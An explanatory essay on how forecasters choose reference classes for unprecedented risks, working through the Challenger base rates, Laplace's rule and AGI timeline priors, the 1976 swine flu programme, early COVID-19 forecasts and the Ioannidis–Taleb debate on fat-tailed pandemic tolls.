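# How experts choose reference classes for unprecedented risks, and how their disagreements can be settled

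## What a reference class is, and why a new risk has too many

A reference class is the set of past cases with which a forecaster compares a new case to estimate its probability. An insurer pricing a driver's policy looks up how often drivers of the same age and district have had accidents. Those drivers are the reference class, and the share of them who had an accident is the base rate. The method works well for insurers, who have millions of drivers to count. It becomes contentious when the event has never happened, because the forecaster has to use the record of other kinds of events. Experts who choose different records can reach estimates that differ by a factor of a hundred.

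The Space Shuttle, for example, had more than one possible reference class. Before January 1986, NASA, the American space agency, had never lost a Shuttle. One possible class was solid-fuel rockets, since each Shuttle used two of them to lift off. In an appendix for the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, the physicist Richard Feynman reported that a range safety officer had studied nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights and found 121 failures, or about 1 in 25. With two rockets per Shuttle, that makes the risk about 8% per flight. NASA officials objected that those rockets had carried no crew. In NASA's crewed programmes, from Mercury in 1961 to the first 24 Shuttle flights, no crew had died after launch, so the base rate in that class was zero. NASA's management put the risk at roughly 1 in 100,000 per flight, according to Big Think.

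On the Shuttle's 25th flight, a joint in one of the solid rockets failed and Challenger broke up with seven people aboard. A single loss does not show which class was the right one, since one loss in 25 flights is plausible whether the risk was 8% or 2%. The full record of 135 flights is better evidence. NASA lost a Shuttle on two of them, or about 1.5%, which is well below the figure based on rockets and about 1,500 times management's figure.

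A forecaster who takes the outside view predicts from the record of similar cases and leaves aside the details of this one. The inside view starts from those details and from how the outcome would come about. An inside-view forecast that sets out the causal steps and estimates each one is a mechanism-based model. An engineer might build one, for example, by combining the failure chances of seals, valves and turbines. A prior is the probability a forecaster holds before taking the specific evidence into account. Base rates often serve as priors, but a hunch can be a prior too. The psychologists Kahneman and Tversky (1977) distinguished the two ideas in *Intuitive Prediction*, where base-rate data are defined by the kind of data they are and a prior by coming before other information. A hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that an event occurs, given that it has not occurred yet. Small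 hazard rates add up, so a rate of 1% a year gives about a 39% chance of the event over fifty years.

### The reference class problem

In the nineteenth century, the English logician John Venn illustrated the difficulty with the chance that John Smith, a man of 50, will live to 61. Smith is also English and has tuberculosis, and men of 50, Englishmen and people with tuberculosis each have their own death rate. In 1949, the philosopher Hans Reichenbach stated the problem in general form, writing that an individual event "may be incorporated in many reference classes", which give different probabilities.

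Venn and Reichenbach were frequentists, who defined probability as the frequency of an outcome in a series of cases. Hubert (2020) notes in *Reviving Frequentism* that they raised the reference class problem as a difficulty in assigning probabilities to single events. Critics only later used it against frequentism itself. Richard von Mises, another frequentist, accepted that the theory has no place for "the probability of winning a battle", because the battle belongs to no suitable series.

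Alan Hájek argued in *The Reference Class Problem Is Your Problem Too* (2007) that the other interpretations of probability face the same problem. The classical interpretation takes a probability to be the share of equally possible outcomes that are favourable, so somebody has to decide how to divide up the possibilities. On the logical interpretation, a probability is the support that a body of evidence gives to a claim, so it depends on which evidence one includes. A propensity, the physical tendency of a set-up to produce an outcome, depends on which features of the set-up one includes in its description. Subjectivists, who treat probabilities as degrees of belief, seem to avoid the problem if they accept any consistent set of beliefs, but Hájek argues that such accounts give no guidance about what to believe and calls them "no-theory theories". A subjectivist who adds that beliefs ought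 to follow the known frequencies has to say which frequencies. *Reference class problem and probabilities in the individual case* (2023) makes the same point about medical patients, arguing that calling a probability a degree of belief doesn't settle which facts ought to constrain the belief.

Hájek concludes that probabilities are conditional from the start. Smith has a chance of living to 61 only given some description of him, such as that he is a consumptive Englishman of 50. Even fixing the class may not fix the probability, because, as Höltgen (2026) observes in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, two mortality tables for the same group can give different numbers.

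Hájek distinguishes two questions about reference classes. The metaphysical question is whether an event has one true reference class, and therefore one true probability. The epistemological question is which class someone should use to form a belief and act on it. Answering the first doesn't necessarily answer the second. Hubert, for example, claims to solve the metaphysical problem by letting fundamental physics determine how a finite series of coin tosses would continue if it went on forever. But Hubert concedes that nobody can usually extract precise predictions from the physics of complicated systems, and agrees with von Mises about single events. So even if the solution succeeds, it doesn't help someone estimate the chance of a war.

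Höltgen, by contrast, writes that the reference class problem "is not actually a problem". The argument is based on calibration, which in Höltgen's sense means that the probabilities given to a set of events add up to the number that occur. A doctor with thousands of patients can find out which way of grouping them gives calibrated forecasts, and then has a practical reason to use that grouping. This seems right, but it depends on having many forecasts to check. Höltgen accepts that we can't hope for calibration in a handful of predictions about grave events. *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* similarly concludes that statistical tools can reduce the problem across many simultaneous predictions but cannot solve it for an individual one. People forecasting unprecedented catastrophes have nothing like the doctor's thousands of cases to check their forecasts against.

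### Where the outside view came from

The case for the outside view grew out of a failure of planning. In the 1970s Daniel Kahneman belonged to a team of academics and teachers in Israel who were writing a high-school curriculum. Each member wrote down how long the work would take, and the guesses ran from 18 to 30 months. Someone then asked the team's curriculum expert how similar teams had fared. He recalled that about 40% had given up and the rest had taken seven to ten years. He also thought the present team was slightly below average. The team carried on as before. The book took eight more years, and by Kahneman's account in McKinsey Quarterly, schools never used it. The expert had already known how similar teams had fared but had not used that knowledge when he wrote down his own guess.

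Kahneman and Amos Tversky called this pattern the planning fallacy and traced it to the way people build a forecast from the parts of a plan. A building opens on time only if there is no strike, late delivery or bad weather. Each of these disruptions is unlikely, but if there are ten, each independent and with a 5% chance, the chance of at least one is 40%. People rarely make this calculation, and the extra time they allow is usually too small. A forecaster who asks how long such projects usually take does not need to list the disruptions, because the durations of past projects already include the delays they caused. *Timid choices and bold forecasts* (Kahneman and Lovallo, 1993) applies the argument to business, where managers tend to treat each decision as unique and neglect the statistics of earlier ones.

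The 1977 procedure does not throw the inside view away. The forecaster picks a reference class, finds its average, makes an intuitive estimate for the case at hand, judges how well such estimates usually predict outcomes, and then moves the estimate towards the average:

corrected estimate = class average + ρ × (intuitive estimate − class average)

Here ρ is the correlation between past predictions and outcomes. Suppose an editor expects a novel to sell 12,000 copies, books of its type sell 4,000 on average, and ρ is about 0.6. The corrected estimate is 4,000 + 0.6 × (12,000 − 4,000) = 8,800. If the editor's impressions had no predictive value, ρ would be zero and the forecast would be 4,000 for every book of that type.

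The formula also shows why the choice of class matters so much for a new risk. When intuition is a poor guide, nearly all of the forecast comes from the class average, which depends on the class chosen. Kahneman and Tversky knew that the choice was awkward even for novels. Books by the same author are a closer comparison than all hardcover novels, but a smaller sample. They also said that some questions, such as when researchers would find a cure for leukaemia, had hardly any base-rate data behind them. They described their procedure as a suggestion that nobody had yet evaluated systematically.

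Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, describes how the method, by then called reference class forecasting, entered British transport policy in 2004. The class for roads held 172 finished projects, four-fifths of which had overrun their budgets by 32% or less. A planner who would accept a one-in-five risk of overspending therefore does not have to predict what will go wrong, and should instead add 32% to the estimate, budgeting £132 million for a £100 million motorway.

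This depended on having 172 finished roads, each with both a forecast and a final cost. Stating the overrun as a percentage made a bypass comparable with a motorway, and statistical tests supported treating the projects within a category as similar in risk. Flyvbjerg acknowledges that the right class is harder to choose for unfamiliar technologies, and that a forecast based on past cases may miss outcomes more extreme than any of them.

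Kahneman and Tversky anticipated that last complaint. They argued that a fallible forecaster can correctly predict a few exceptional outcomes only by wrongly predicting many others, and that in most situations the false alarms do too much harm. This is persuasive for book sales, but less so when the exceptional outcome would kill millions of people, since one correct warning may then justify many false alarms.

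### One label for many methods

The success of reference class forecasting made the phrase "outside view" respected, and people began to use the phrase for other things. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher on AI risk, objected to this in 2021 in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Taboo "Outside View"*. His list of what he had heard people call the outside view included reference class forecasting, extrapolating a trend, averaging several methods, deferring to surveys or markets, adjusting an estimate slightly to offset a suspected bias, and distrusting a claim because it sounds like science fiction. One well-known model of when advanced AI will arrive appeared both on this list and on his list of inside views. He guessed that only about a fifth of uses still involved a reference class.

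Kokotajlo thought each of the methods was appropriate somewhere, but he objected to people using the evidence for one to justify all the others. Studies of planners show that a record of finished projects improves forecasts of the next project, not that a feeling of implausibility improves any forecast. He also wanted to distinguish reference classes from analogies, which have smaller samples and looser similarities. By that standard, many of the "reference classes" for unprecedented risks are analogies, including some with only two or three members. He proposed dropping the terms "outside view" and "inside view" and naming the method instead. One can accept his diagnosis and still use "outside view", provided that the term keeps its original meaning and whoever takes an outside view can list the cases behind it.

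### Estimating from a record with no events in it

If an event has never occurred in the chosen class, its base rate is zero, which is hardly ever a sensible forecast. The usual remedy is Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession. If an event has occurred s times in n trials, the rule puts its chance on the next trial at (s+1)/(n+2). This follows from assuming that the event has a fixed chance per trial, that the trials are independent, and that before the first trial every value of this chance between 0 and 1 was equally likely. The effect is to add one imaginary occurrence and one imaginary non-occurrence to the record. After 24 Shuttle flights without a loss, the rule gives 1/26, or 3.8%, for the 25th. To reach management's 1 in 100,000, NASA would have needed 99,998 flights without a loss, which would take about 274 years at one launch a day. Forecasters have applied the same formula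 to the years without a nuclear war.

The fixed chance is a strong assumption. Every use of a base rate relies on some version of stationarity, which means that the process producing the events has not changed over the record. Flyvbjerg's projects come close to meeting this assumption, because cost forecasts had not become more accurate in the 70 years for which there were data. Rockets do not meet it, because engineers find design errors on a new rocket's first flights and fix them. For this reason, Feynman thought 1 in 50 was a more reasonable failure rate for mature rockets than 1 in 25. A longer record gives forecasters a steadier estimate because it contains more events, but its early part may come from a time when technology, medicine or politics were different.

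Another difficulty is that a long, quiet record can be weaker evidence of safety than it looks. This happens when the distribution of event sizes has a fat tail, meaning that extreme events are common enough to dominate the average. Suppose a type of disaster can kill anywhere from 1 to 10,000 people, and a death toll ten times as large is about ten times as rare. Only about 1% of these disasters kill more than 100 people, but they account for half of all expected deaths. A record of 50 disasters has a 60% chance of including none that killed more than 100 people, and the average toll in such a record would miss the half of expected deaths that comes from larger disasters. Human height doesn't have a fat tail, because no single person can noticeably shift the average height of a crowd.

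### Cases, starting dates and trials

Disputes over the base rate of a new risk are about three choices. The first is what counts as a case. Counting only Shuttle losses gives no cases in 24 flights, while counting failures of any solid rocket gives 121 cases. Someone who counts near misses would also include the eroded seals that engineers had found in the boosters after several Shuttle flights. A broader definition includes more cases, but the added cases are less like the feared event. Changing the units sometimes helps, as when planners compared percentage overruns instead of costs, but nobody has found an equivalent for most catastrophes.

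A forecaster must also decide when the record starts. *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) roughly as a program that can do virtually any cognitive task as well and as cheaply as a human. Suppose a forecaster at the start of 2021 wants to estimate the probability that AGI arrives that year, and treats each calendar year as a trial. If the record starts in 1956, when the field of AI held its founding workshop, it contains 65 years without AGI, and the rule of succession gives 1/67, or 1.5%. If it starts in 2012, when the current style of machine learning took off, it contains nine such years, and the rule gives 1/11, or 9%. The later start raises the estimate sixfold because it leaves out 56 years without AGI. There are reasons for either date, and the rule doesn't specify which to use.

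Using Laplace's rule also requires deciding what counts as a trial. If each year is a trial, the rule implies that in 1956 AGI had a 50% chance of arriving within the year, and if each month is a trial, the chance was 92%. Neither figure is believable, because the rule assumes that every possible chance of success per trial was equally likely at the outset. The choice between months and years matters less as the record grows, and by 2021 both give about 1.5% for the following year. Other kinds of trial make a lasting difference. If a trial is one researcher's work for one year, a fast-growing field may have as many trials in the next decade as in its whole past. The rule then gives about a 50% chance of AGI in that decade, compared with 13% if each calendar year is a trial.

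Davidson's solution, explained in Epoch AI's *Grokking Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, is to let the forecaster choose the probability of success on the first trial. If that probability is p, the chance of success on the next trial after n failures is 1/(1/p + n). Laplace's rule is the special case in which p is one half. Davidson deliberately set aside most of what was known about the state of AI research and estimated the chance of AGI by 2036 at about 8%, with other plausible choices giving 1% to 18%. In the online discussion of that article, a critic objected that the history of AI has no clear-cut first trial, let alone one with a sensible probability. Another participant pointed out that the result depends mostly on the first-trial probability, and that Davidson had obtained it from reference classes of earlier technologies.

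## The 1976 swine flu alarm and the first months of COVID-19

In January 1976, an influenza virus that normally infects pigs spread among recruits at Fort Dix, an army training camp in New Jersey. Doctors confirmed thirteen cases, one fatal, and blood tests suggested that as many as 500 recruits had caught the virus. Six weeks after a government laboratory identified it, President Gerald Ford announced a plan to vaccinate the whole country. *The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978) reconstructs the decision from official files and interviews with participants. The experts interviewed had known almost nothing about how the virus would behave, so they had relied on comparisons with earlier pandemics.

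The comparison with 1918 frightened people. The new virus was related to the one experts blamed for that year's pandemic, which was then estimated to have killed 20 million people, about 500,000 of them in the United States. Hardly anyone under 50 would have antibodies against the new virus. This was a good reason to think it could spread, but not that it would kill on the same scale. No laboratory test could measure how deadly a strain was, and the same type of virus had been mild when it circulated in the 1920s. Doctors in 1976 also had antibiotics for the bacterial pneumonia that had killed many of the 1918 victims.

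Experts also had a theory about when pandemics occur. Edwin Kilbourne, a leading American influenza researcher, published an article in the New York Times on the day the laboratory identified the virus. He pointed out that pandemics had come in 1946, 1957 and 1968, eleven years apart, which suggested another in 1979. But three pandemics give only two intervals. Neustadt and Fineberg cite a historical review of 250 years that found ten definite pandemics and ten possible ones. The gaps between the definite ones ranged from 10 to 49 years, with no regular cycle. That record implies a chance of about 4% a year, or 8% if the possible pandemics count. The next major change in the virus came in 1977, two years before Kilbourne's date, but it brought back a mild strain from the 1950s, not the virus from Fort Dix.

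Reuel Stallones, the dean of a public health school in Texas, used a narrower class. He argued that whenever a new strain had passed from person to person before, a pandemic had followed. Virologists could not isolate influenza viruses until the 1930s, so the undisputed cases were 1957 and 1968. Under Laplace's rule, two pandemics from two new strains would give a 75% chance of another. But this class probably left out most of the strains that infected a few people and then died out, because nobody would have noticed them. The Fort Dix virus itself was found because New Jersey's chief epidemiologist bet that the camp was in the middle of an influenza epidemic, and an army doctor sent samples to a laboratory to settle the bet.

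The outbreak itself also provided some evidence. By 10 March, health officials had searched the rest of New Jersey, other army camps and foreign countries, and found no other place where the virus was passing between people. Even at Fort Dix, a common flu strain had become dominant.

### Private odds and public statements

On that day, the advisory committee on immunisation met at the Center for Disease Control (CDC), the federal agency responsible for tracking epidemics. Kilbourne thought a pandemic very likely. Most of the others later told Neustadt and Fineberg that they had put the chance between 2% and 20%. They did not mention these figures at the meeting, because they regarded them as personal judgments, not science.

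The figures were not unreasonable, and the 250-year base rate falls within their range. But a virus can spread without being severe, and Neustadt and Fineberg suspect that some advisers would have applied the same odds twice, first to the virus spreading and then to it being as deadly as in 1918. An adviser who put both at 2% would have given a repeat of 1918 a 1 in 2,500 chance, while one who put both at 20% would have given it a 1 in 25 chance. So people who all agreed that a pandemic was "possible" could have differed a hundredfold on the chance of the outcome they most feared.

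The uncertainty disappeared as the advice went up through the government. David Sencer, the CDC's director, wrote in a memorandum that there was a "strong possibility" of widespread swine flu, and mentioned 1918 among his facts. Two days later David Mathews, the secretary of health, told the budget director that the virus "will kill one million Americans in 1976". He had apparently doubled the American death toll of 1918 because the population had doubled.

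Ford's health officials told him that the probability was "unknown". In July, after months without a new case anywhere, he asked whether anything had changed, and Theodore Cooper, the assistant secretary for health, said no. Most specialists by then thought the odds were falling every week, but as Neustadt and Fineberg observe, a probability described as "unknown" can't be said to fall. If Cooper had said 10% in March, Ford could have asked him for an updated figure in July.

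One committee member, Russell Alexander, had asked in March what evidence would persuade the government to stockpile the vaccine instead of injecting it. Nobody answered him. Sencer's staff had already rejected a stockpile, reasoning that air travellers could spread the virus across the country faster than clinics could vaccinate people, and that the vaccine took two weeks to work. Neustadt and Fineberg think the government should have made the vaccine but waited for another outbreak before using it.

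Vaccinations began on 1 October, and more than 40 million civilians had been vaccinated by mid-December. In that time doctors found a single case of swine flu that they could not trace directly to pigs. They also began to report Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare and sometimes fatal paralysis, in vaccinated people. Early data suggested that vaccination raised the risk of the syndrome elevenfold, to about 1 in 105,000, with a 1 in 2 million risk of death. For 40 million people, this implies roughly 380 cases and 20 deaths. Ford suspended the programme on 16 December, and mass vaccination never resumed.

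The advisers' odds may have been right even though no epidemic came, since something with a 10% chance usually doesn't happen. Such odds may also have been high enough to justify vaccination. The pandemic of 1957 killed more than 60,000 Americans. If the vaccine prevented 70% of deaths in a similar pandemic, vaccinating everyone would have saved 42,000 lives, while the vaccine would have caused about 100 deaths whether or not a pandemic came. Counting only deaths, the programme would have been worthwhile unless the chance of a pandemic was below about 1 in 400. This calculation uses the vaccine's risk, which nobody knew in March, and ignores the option of waiting. It still suggests that the more serious mistake was carrying on for nine months without revising the odds.

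### Flu, SARS and the growth of cases

Experts had more comparisons to draw on when COVID-19 appeared. SARS, caused by a related coronavirus, had killed about 800 people in 2002 and 2003 before health authorities contained it. Seasonal flu was a familiar respiratory virus that killed many people without overwhelming society.

Past alarms about disease were another possible reference class. Ioannidis, Cripps and Tanner (2020), in *Forecasting for COVID-19 has failed*, recall that modellers predicted 3,100 to 65,000 British deaths from a later swine flu, which killed 457 people. Forecasts of British deaths from the human form of mad cow disease had ranged from 50 to 150,000, and the eventual number was near the bottom of that range. A forecaster who put COVID-19 in this class would have expected the early warnings to be exaggerated.

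Other people reasoned from the growth in cases. If infections double every four days, 10,000 infections become more than 3 million in 34 days. For them, whether previous outbreaks had died out mattered less than whether anything would stop this one. Projecting growth doesn't require a model of how the disease spreads. Petropoulos and Makridakis (2020), in *Forecasting the novel coronavirus COVID-19*, extended the curve of confirmed cases, assuming that the past pattern would continue. They forecast a further rise with a wide margin of error, and warned that underestimating the spread would be much worse than overestimating it.

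### An estimate of 10,000 American deaths

The best-known low figure came from John Ioannidis, a professor of medicine and epidemiology at Stanford University. *A fiasco in the making* (Ioannidis 2020), published in the health news outlet STAT on 17 March, argued that governments were making drastic decisions without reliable data, in particular on how many people had caught the virus. Since doctors mostly tested people who were very ill, the share of confirmed cases who died was bound to exaggerate the danger to an average infected person.

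He therefore turned to the Diamond Princess, a cruise ship that Japan had quarantined in February. Health workers had tested nearly everyone on board, so their count included mild infections. Seven of the 700 infected people, or 1%, had died. But the passengers were mostly elderly, and older people were much more likely to die. Ioannidis adjusted for the ages of the American population and got a fatality rate of 0.125%. Seven deaths is a small sample, so he allowed for a true rate five times lower or higher, from 0.025% to 0.625%. He then considered other sources of error, such as passengers who might still die, and arrived at a range of 0.05% to 1%.

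This was a careful use of a small reference class, though experts could disagree about the adjustment for age. Science News' *Cruise ship outbreak helps pin down how deadly the new coronavirus is* reported an estimate, based on the same ship, that 0.5% of infections in China ended in death. That is four times Ioannidis's adjusted figure for the United States, even though China has a smaller share of old people.

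To get a number of deaths, Ioannidis took 0.3% as a middling fatality rate and supposed that 1% of Americans would catch the virus:

deaths = 330 million × 1% × 0.3% ≈ 10,000

He added that if nobody had known about the new virus, this many deaths would have gone unnoticed among those from flu-like illness. *A retrospective assessment of COVID-19 model performance in the USA* reports that the CDC had counted more than one million American deaths from COVID-19 by 2022. The figure of 10,000 was too low by a factor of more than a hundred.

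The actual toll shows which input was wrong. With only 3.3 million infections, a million deaths would require a fatality rate of 30%, far above any rate consistent with the Diamond Princess data. Even at 1%, the top of Ioannidis's range, a million deaths would require 100 million infections, or about 30% of the population. At 0.3%, they would require 330 million, or nearly everyone. The assumed share of people infected was therefore at least thirty times too low. The assumed fatality rate may also have been somewhat low, but that error was much smaller.

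Ioannidis derived the fatality rate from data, with a range that spanned a factor of twenty, but he assumed the share of people infected. Past pandemics would have been a better guide to that share than a round number. Neustadt and Fineberg attribute the deaths of 1957 to the very large number of people who caught that virus, since fewer than 0.1% of influenza cases are fatal. At that rate, more than 60,000 deaths means at least 60 million infections, or about a third of Americans at the time. If Ioannidis had assumed that a third of the population would catch the coronavirus, his fatality rate would have given about 330,000 deaths.

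Ioannidis later objected to people calling the 10,000 deaths a prediction. He and his colleagues say the article presented the figure as one of two extreme scenarios, the other being 50 million deaths worldwide, to show how uncertain the situation was. The article mainly argued for better data. But 10,000 was not the lowest figure its assumptions allowed, since a fatality rate of 0.05% would have given fewer than 2,000 deaths. A reader could reasonably have taken 10,000 as a plausible outcome.

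Stanford FSI's *Is the Coronavirus as Deadly as They Say* also focused on the fatality rate, arguing that bias in testing could make the difference between 20,000 deaths and 2 million. Both articles were right that official fatality figures were too high. But a lower fatality rate did not make the epidemic small, because a virus that kills a small fraction of those infected can still kill many people if almost everyone catches it.

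### What other experts expected

Two surveys recorded what other experts expected that spring. In *An expert judgment model to predict early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic*, McAndrew and Reich repeatedly surveyed American infectious disease modellers between February and May 2020. On 16 March, the day before the STAT article, they began asking for the smallest, most likely and largest number of US deaths by the end of the year. The combined forecast from that first round was about 200,000, with a very wide range. The actual number was roughly 350,000, so the forecast was too low by less than a factor of two. The country had recorded only about a hundred deaths when the experts made it.

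McAndrew and Reich combined the answers in a linear pool, giving each expert equal weight. The pool was rarely the most accurate forecast on any one question, but it was more consistently accurate than any individual expert. In later rounds, they changed the question format to ask for percentiles, such as a number of deaths the experts thought had only a 5% chance of being too high. A "smallest possible" number is harder to score, because one person may mean a number with a 1-in-10 chance of being too high and another a number with a 1-in-1,000 chance.

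*How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* (Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter, 2021) compared 140 experts with 2,086 members of the public in Britain. In April 2020, each person answered four questions about the effects of the pandemic by the end of the year, giving a best estimate and a range that they thought had a 75% chance of containing the true answer. A well-calibrated person's ranges should contain three of the four answers on average. The experts' ranges contained an average of 1.8, and the experts substantially underestimated how large the pandemic would become.

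The public did worse than the experts, and so did the quarter of the public who scored highest on a numeracy test. Expertise evidently helped, but the experts still misjudged how wrong they might be. In April 2020 the typical expert also underestimated the threat, whereas the list of past false alarms would suggest that experts exaggerate.

### The record of the epidemic models

Many people who reasoned from growth were also badly wrong, and Ioannidis and colleagues collected examples. In late March, one prominent forecast put the United States at 100 million cases within four weeks, assuming cases would keep doubling every four days. At that rate, cases multiply by 128 in four weeks. If they double every eight days instead, they multiply by only about 11. The forecast therefore depended almost entirely on people not changing their behaviour, and they did change it. When the state of Georgia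 reopened its economy, a model from Massachusetts General Hospital predicted more than 23,000 deaths within a month, but the actual number was 896.

Forecasts of hospital demand were often far too high, and some models could not even predict the next day's deaths reliably. Ioannidis and colleagues blame poor data, wrong assumptions and groupthink, among other things. They also argue that the errors did harm, because hospitals emptied their wards for patients who never came, while people with heart attacks avoided going to hospital.

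Forecasters' models did not improve much with practice. *Accuracy of US CDC COVID-19 forecasting models* reports that about two-thirds of the case models listed by the CDC did worse than a forecast that cases would stay the same, and a third did worse than a straight-line trend. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* covers 9.7 million forecasts by 24 teams for one to four weeks ahead. When cases were growing in the three largest waves of the period, fewer than half of the outcomes fell within the forecasters' 95% ranges. Not all of these models represented the causes of transmission, so this is evidence about epidemic forecasting in general. Still, it is hard to claim that knowing how epidemics spread made the forecasts precise.

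Some of the misses are less clear than they look. A forecast of what will happen if nobody acts cannot be scored against what happened after governments closed schools and people stayed at home. On 16 March 2020, modellers at Imperial College London estimated that an uncontrolled epidemic would kill 2.2 million Americans. The eventual toll was about half that, after restrictions, changes in behaviour and vaccines. The estimate is therefore difficult to count as a failure, though the outcome doesn't confirm the model either. The forecast for Georgia is easier to fault, because it was about what would happen after a specific policy that the state did adopt.

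### The debate between Ioannidis and Taleb

In June 2020 the forecasting researchers Pierre Pinson and Spyros Makridakis arranged a debate between Ioannidis and Nassim Taleb for the International Journal of Forecasting. Taleb, a former trader, had become famous for *The Black Swan*, his book about rare events with enormous effects. Each side published an essay and then a longer reply.

Ioannidis and Taleb both thought forecasting had failed, but for different reasons. According to the International Institute of Forecasters' *Learning from the positions of Nassim N. Taleb and John P. Ioannidis* (2020), Ioannidis regarded forecasts as necessary for policy but unreliable, while Taleb rejected basing policy on a single predicted number.

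Taleb's objection is mathematical. Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo (2020), in *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables*, start from earlier work by two of them on 72 historical epidemics, which found that death tolls have an extremely fat tail. In such a distribution, the chance that a large epidemic kills more than x people falls roughly as

P(X > x) ∝ x^(−α)

The imaginary disasters in the previous section, where a toll ten times as large was ten times as rare, had an α of 1. Taleb and colleagues estimate that α is below 1 for pandemics, which makes the largest events matter even more. If the death toll had no upper limit, the average would be infinite. The world's population sets a limit, but a forecaster who predicts the average is still predicting a number that cannot be learned from the historical record.

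They connect the fat tail to exponential growth. Suppose a forecaster expects ten doublings but thinks that eight and twelve are equally likely. Ten doublings multiply the initial number by 1,024. Eight multiply it by 256 and twelve by 4,096, and the average of those two is 2,176. Being unsure about the growth rate has more than doubled the expected toll. In a more general version, let r be the total growth over the epidemic, so that the toll is X = e^r, and suppose that the chance of r exceeding y is e^(−λy). Then

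P(X > x) = P(r > ln x) = x^(−λ)

A fairly ordinary distribution for growth has become a fat-tailed distribution for deaths. The formula overstates the probability of very high death tolls, since epidemics slow down as people become immune or more cautious. But it shows why someone who is unsure how fast a disease will spread should raise their estimate of the average toll.

Taleb and colleagues conclude from this that uncertainty is a reason to act early. Good evidence about a rare catastrophe may come too late to prevent it, and an epidemic is easiest to stop when it is small. They also reject comparisons between the risks of dying from COVID-19 and dying in a car accident, because an infection can multiply, whereas one person's crash does not make their neighbours more likely to crash. An epidemic can therefore be a very large risk for a country even when the risk to each individual is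 small.

Ioannidis and colleagues reply that precautions can also be dangerous. Taleb had compared waiting for evidence to waiting for an accident before putting on a seat belt. Ioannidis and colleagues argue that a seat belt has almost no downside, while a long lockdown is more like banning all travel. They cite an estimate that prolonged lockdowns could cause 1.4 million extra deaths from tuberculosis by 2025, and ask that anyone who considers the worst case for the virus also consider the worst case for the measures against it. They also ask which worst case policymakers should prepare for, since one can always imagine a worse but less likely one.

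This last question is a serious problem for Taleb's position. He and his co-authors answer part of it by limiting their argument to risks that multiply and threaten whole societies. They also argue that government measures did not cause all the economic damage, since frightened customers stay away from restaurants anyway, as they did in Sweden. But a government cannot work out from these points how much to spend on preventing a very unlikely disaster.

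The two sides agreed more on practical measures than their tone suggests. Taleb and colleagues call lockdowns a painful substitute for the early border controls and quarantines that governments had neglected, and they favour cheap measures such as masks. Ioannidis and colleagues also recommend masks, along with hand washing and avoiding mass gatherings. They accept that an immediate lockdown made sense in March, when tens of millions of deaths seemed possible.

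They disagreed more sharply about what to do as evidence came in. Ioannidis and colleagues wanted to revise the forecasts, and the restrictions, once researchers had measured how deadly the virus was and whom it killed. Taleb and colleagues say that the tail stays the same however much one learns about a particular disease. Ioannidis seems to have the better argument. The distribution of past death tolls describes pandemics in general, and learning that a particular virus kills fewer than 1% of the people it infects greatly lowers the chance that it will kill half of humanity, even allowing for mutations. But Taleb was right that waiting for such measurements before acting would have been harmful, because the number of infections was doubling every few days.

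The statistician Andrew Gelman partly agreed with both sides. In *(Some) forecasting for COVID-19 has failed* (2020), he agreed with Taleb that "point forecasts are close to useless", but added that forecasting a whole distribution is really hard. Taleb and colleagues think even this understates the difficulty, because a distribution built from past observations will miss the extreme events that matter most.

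The two sides also disagreed about what counts as a case. Ioannidis and colleagues accuse Taleb of selection bias, because historians remember the worst epidemics and forget the rest. They say tens of millions of outbreaks must have killed a couple of people each, and thousands may have killed more than 1,000. In the data Taleb used, the first epidemic to originate in sub-Saharan Africa was HIV/AIDS, around 1920, which is not believable. Taleb and colleagues answer that they were studying only pandemics with more than 1,000 deaths, and that it is right to select extreme events when studying extremes. They drew random sets of 30 from the 72 events and found a similarly fat tail each time.

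That reply is a good answer to the complaint about tiny outbreaks, which have no bearing on how severe the large ones are. It is weaker against the claim that thousands of epidemics above the threshold are missing. If historians recorded most epidemics that killed a million people but few that killed 5,000, every random sample of their records would have the same bias, and the tail would look fatter than it is. The missing epidemics matter even more when estimating how likely a new outbreak is to become a pandemic. The reference class for that estimate should include small outbreaks too, just as it should have included the forgotten strains in 1976.

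## How often severe pandemics occur

*Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2020) lists 72 epidemics, from the plague of Athens in 429 BC to the first months of COVID-19. Taleb later defended this list against Ioannidis. Eighteen of the epidemics killed at least a million people, a rate of about 0.7% a year. But five of the eighteen began after 1900, so a forecaster who counts only the years from 1900 to 2019 gets about 4% a year, nearly six times as high.

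Part of the gap comes from population growth. A million deaths was about 0.5% of humanity during the plague of Cyprian in the third century, but 0.03% during the influenza pandemic of 1968. Cirillo and Taleb therefore also scaled each death toll to the present population. On that scale, 14 epidemics killed the equivalent of at least 10 million people each, which is a rate of 0.6% a year. Two of them, the 1918 influenza and HIV/AIDS, began after 1900, so the rate since then is 1.7% a year, and the gap narrows to threefold.

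Missing epidemics probably explain much of the rest. Corral (2020), in *Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics*, points out that the list has only one epidemic between 735 and 1485, the Black Death, but eleven since 2008. It also omits ten Spanish epidemics that each killed more than 10,000 people. Corral notes that Cirillo and Taleb could not make up for such gaps by deleting a few epidemics at random and repeating their analysis.

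### The size of the largest epidemics

Cirillo and Taleb were less interested in how often epidemics occur than in how large they can become. For epidemics that kill more than u people, they estimated the chance of a toll above x as

P(X > x) = (1 + ξ(x − u)/β)^(−1/ξ)

with u at about 200,000, β at about 1.2 million and ξ at 1.62. When x is large, this falls roughly as x^(−0.62), so the α of the previous section is 0.62.

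Because no epidemic can kill more people than are alive, they stretched the scale of death tolls so that a toll equal to the world's population became infinite, while the tolls seen so far hardly changed. They fitted the curve on the stretched scale and then converted the results back. The estimated average for an epidemic above the threshold was 20.1 million deaths, compared with 13.9 million in the record. The estimate is higher because it allows for epidemics larger than any on record.

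Corral doubts that 72 epidemics are enough to establish the shape of the tail. A log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the toll follows a bell curve, fits them just as well, and its average is finite even without a population limit. The choice of distribution greatly changes the expected number of deaths. When Corral first submitted the paper, COVID-19 had killed about a million people. The 18 earlier epidemics that reached a million deaths killed 21 million people on average. The log-normal curve gave an expected toll of 109 million, and a power law with α below 1 gave infinity.

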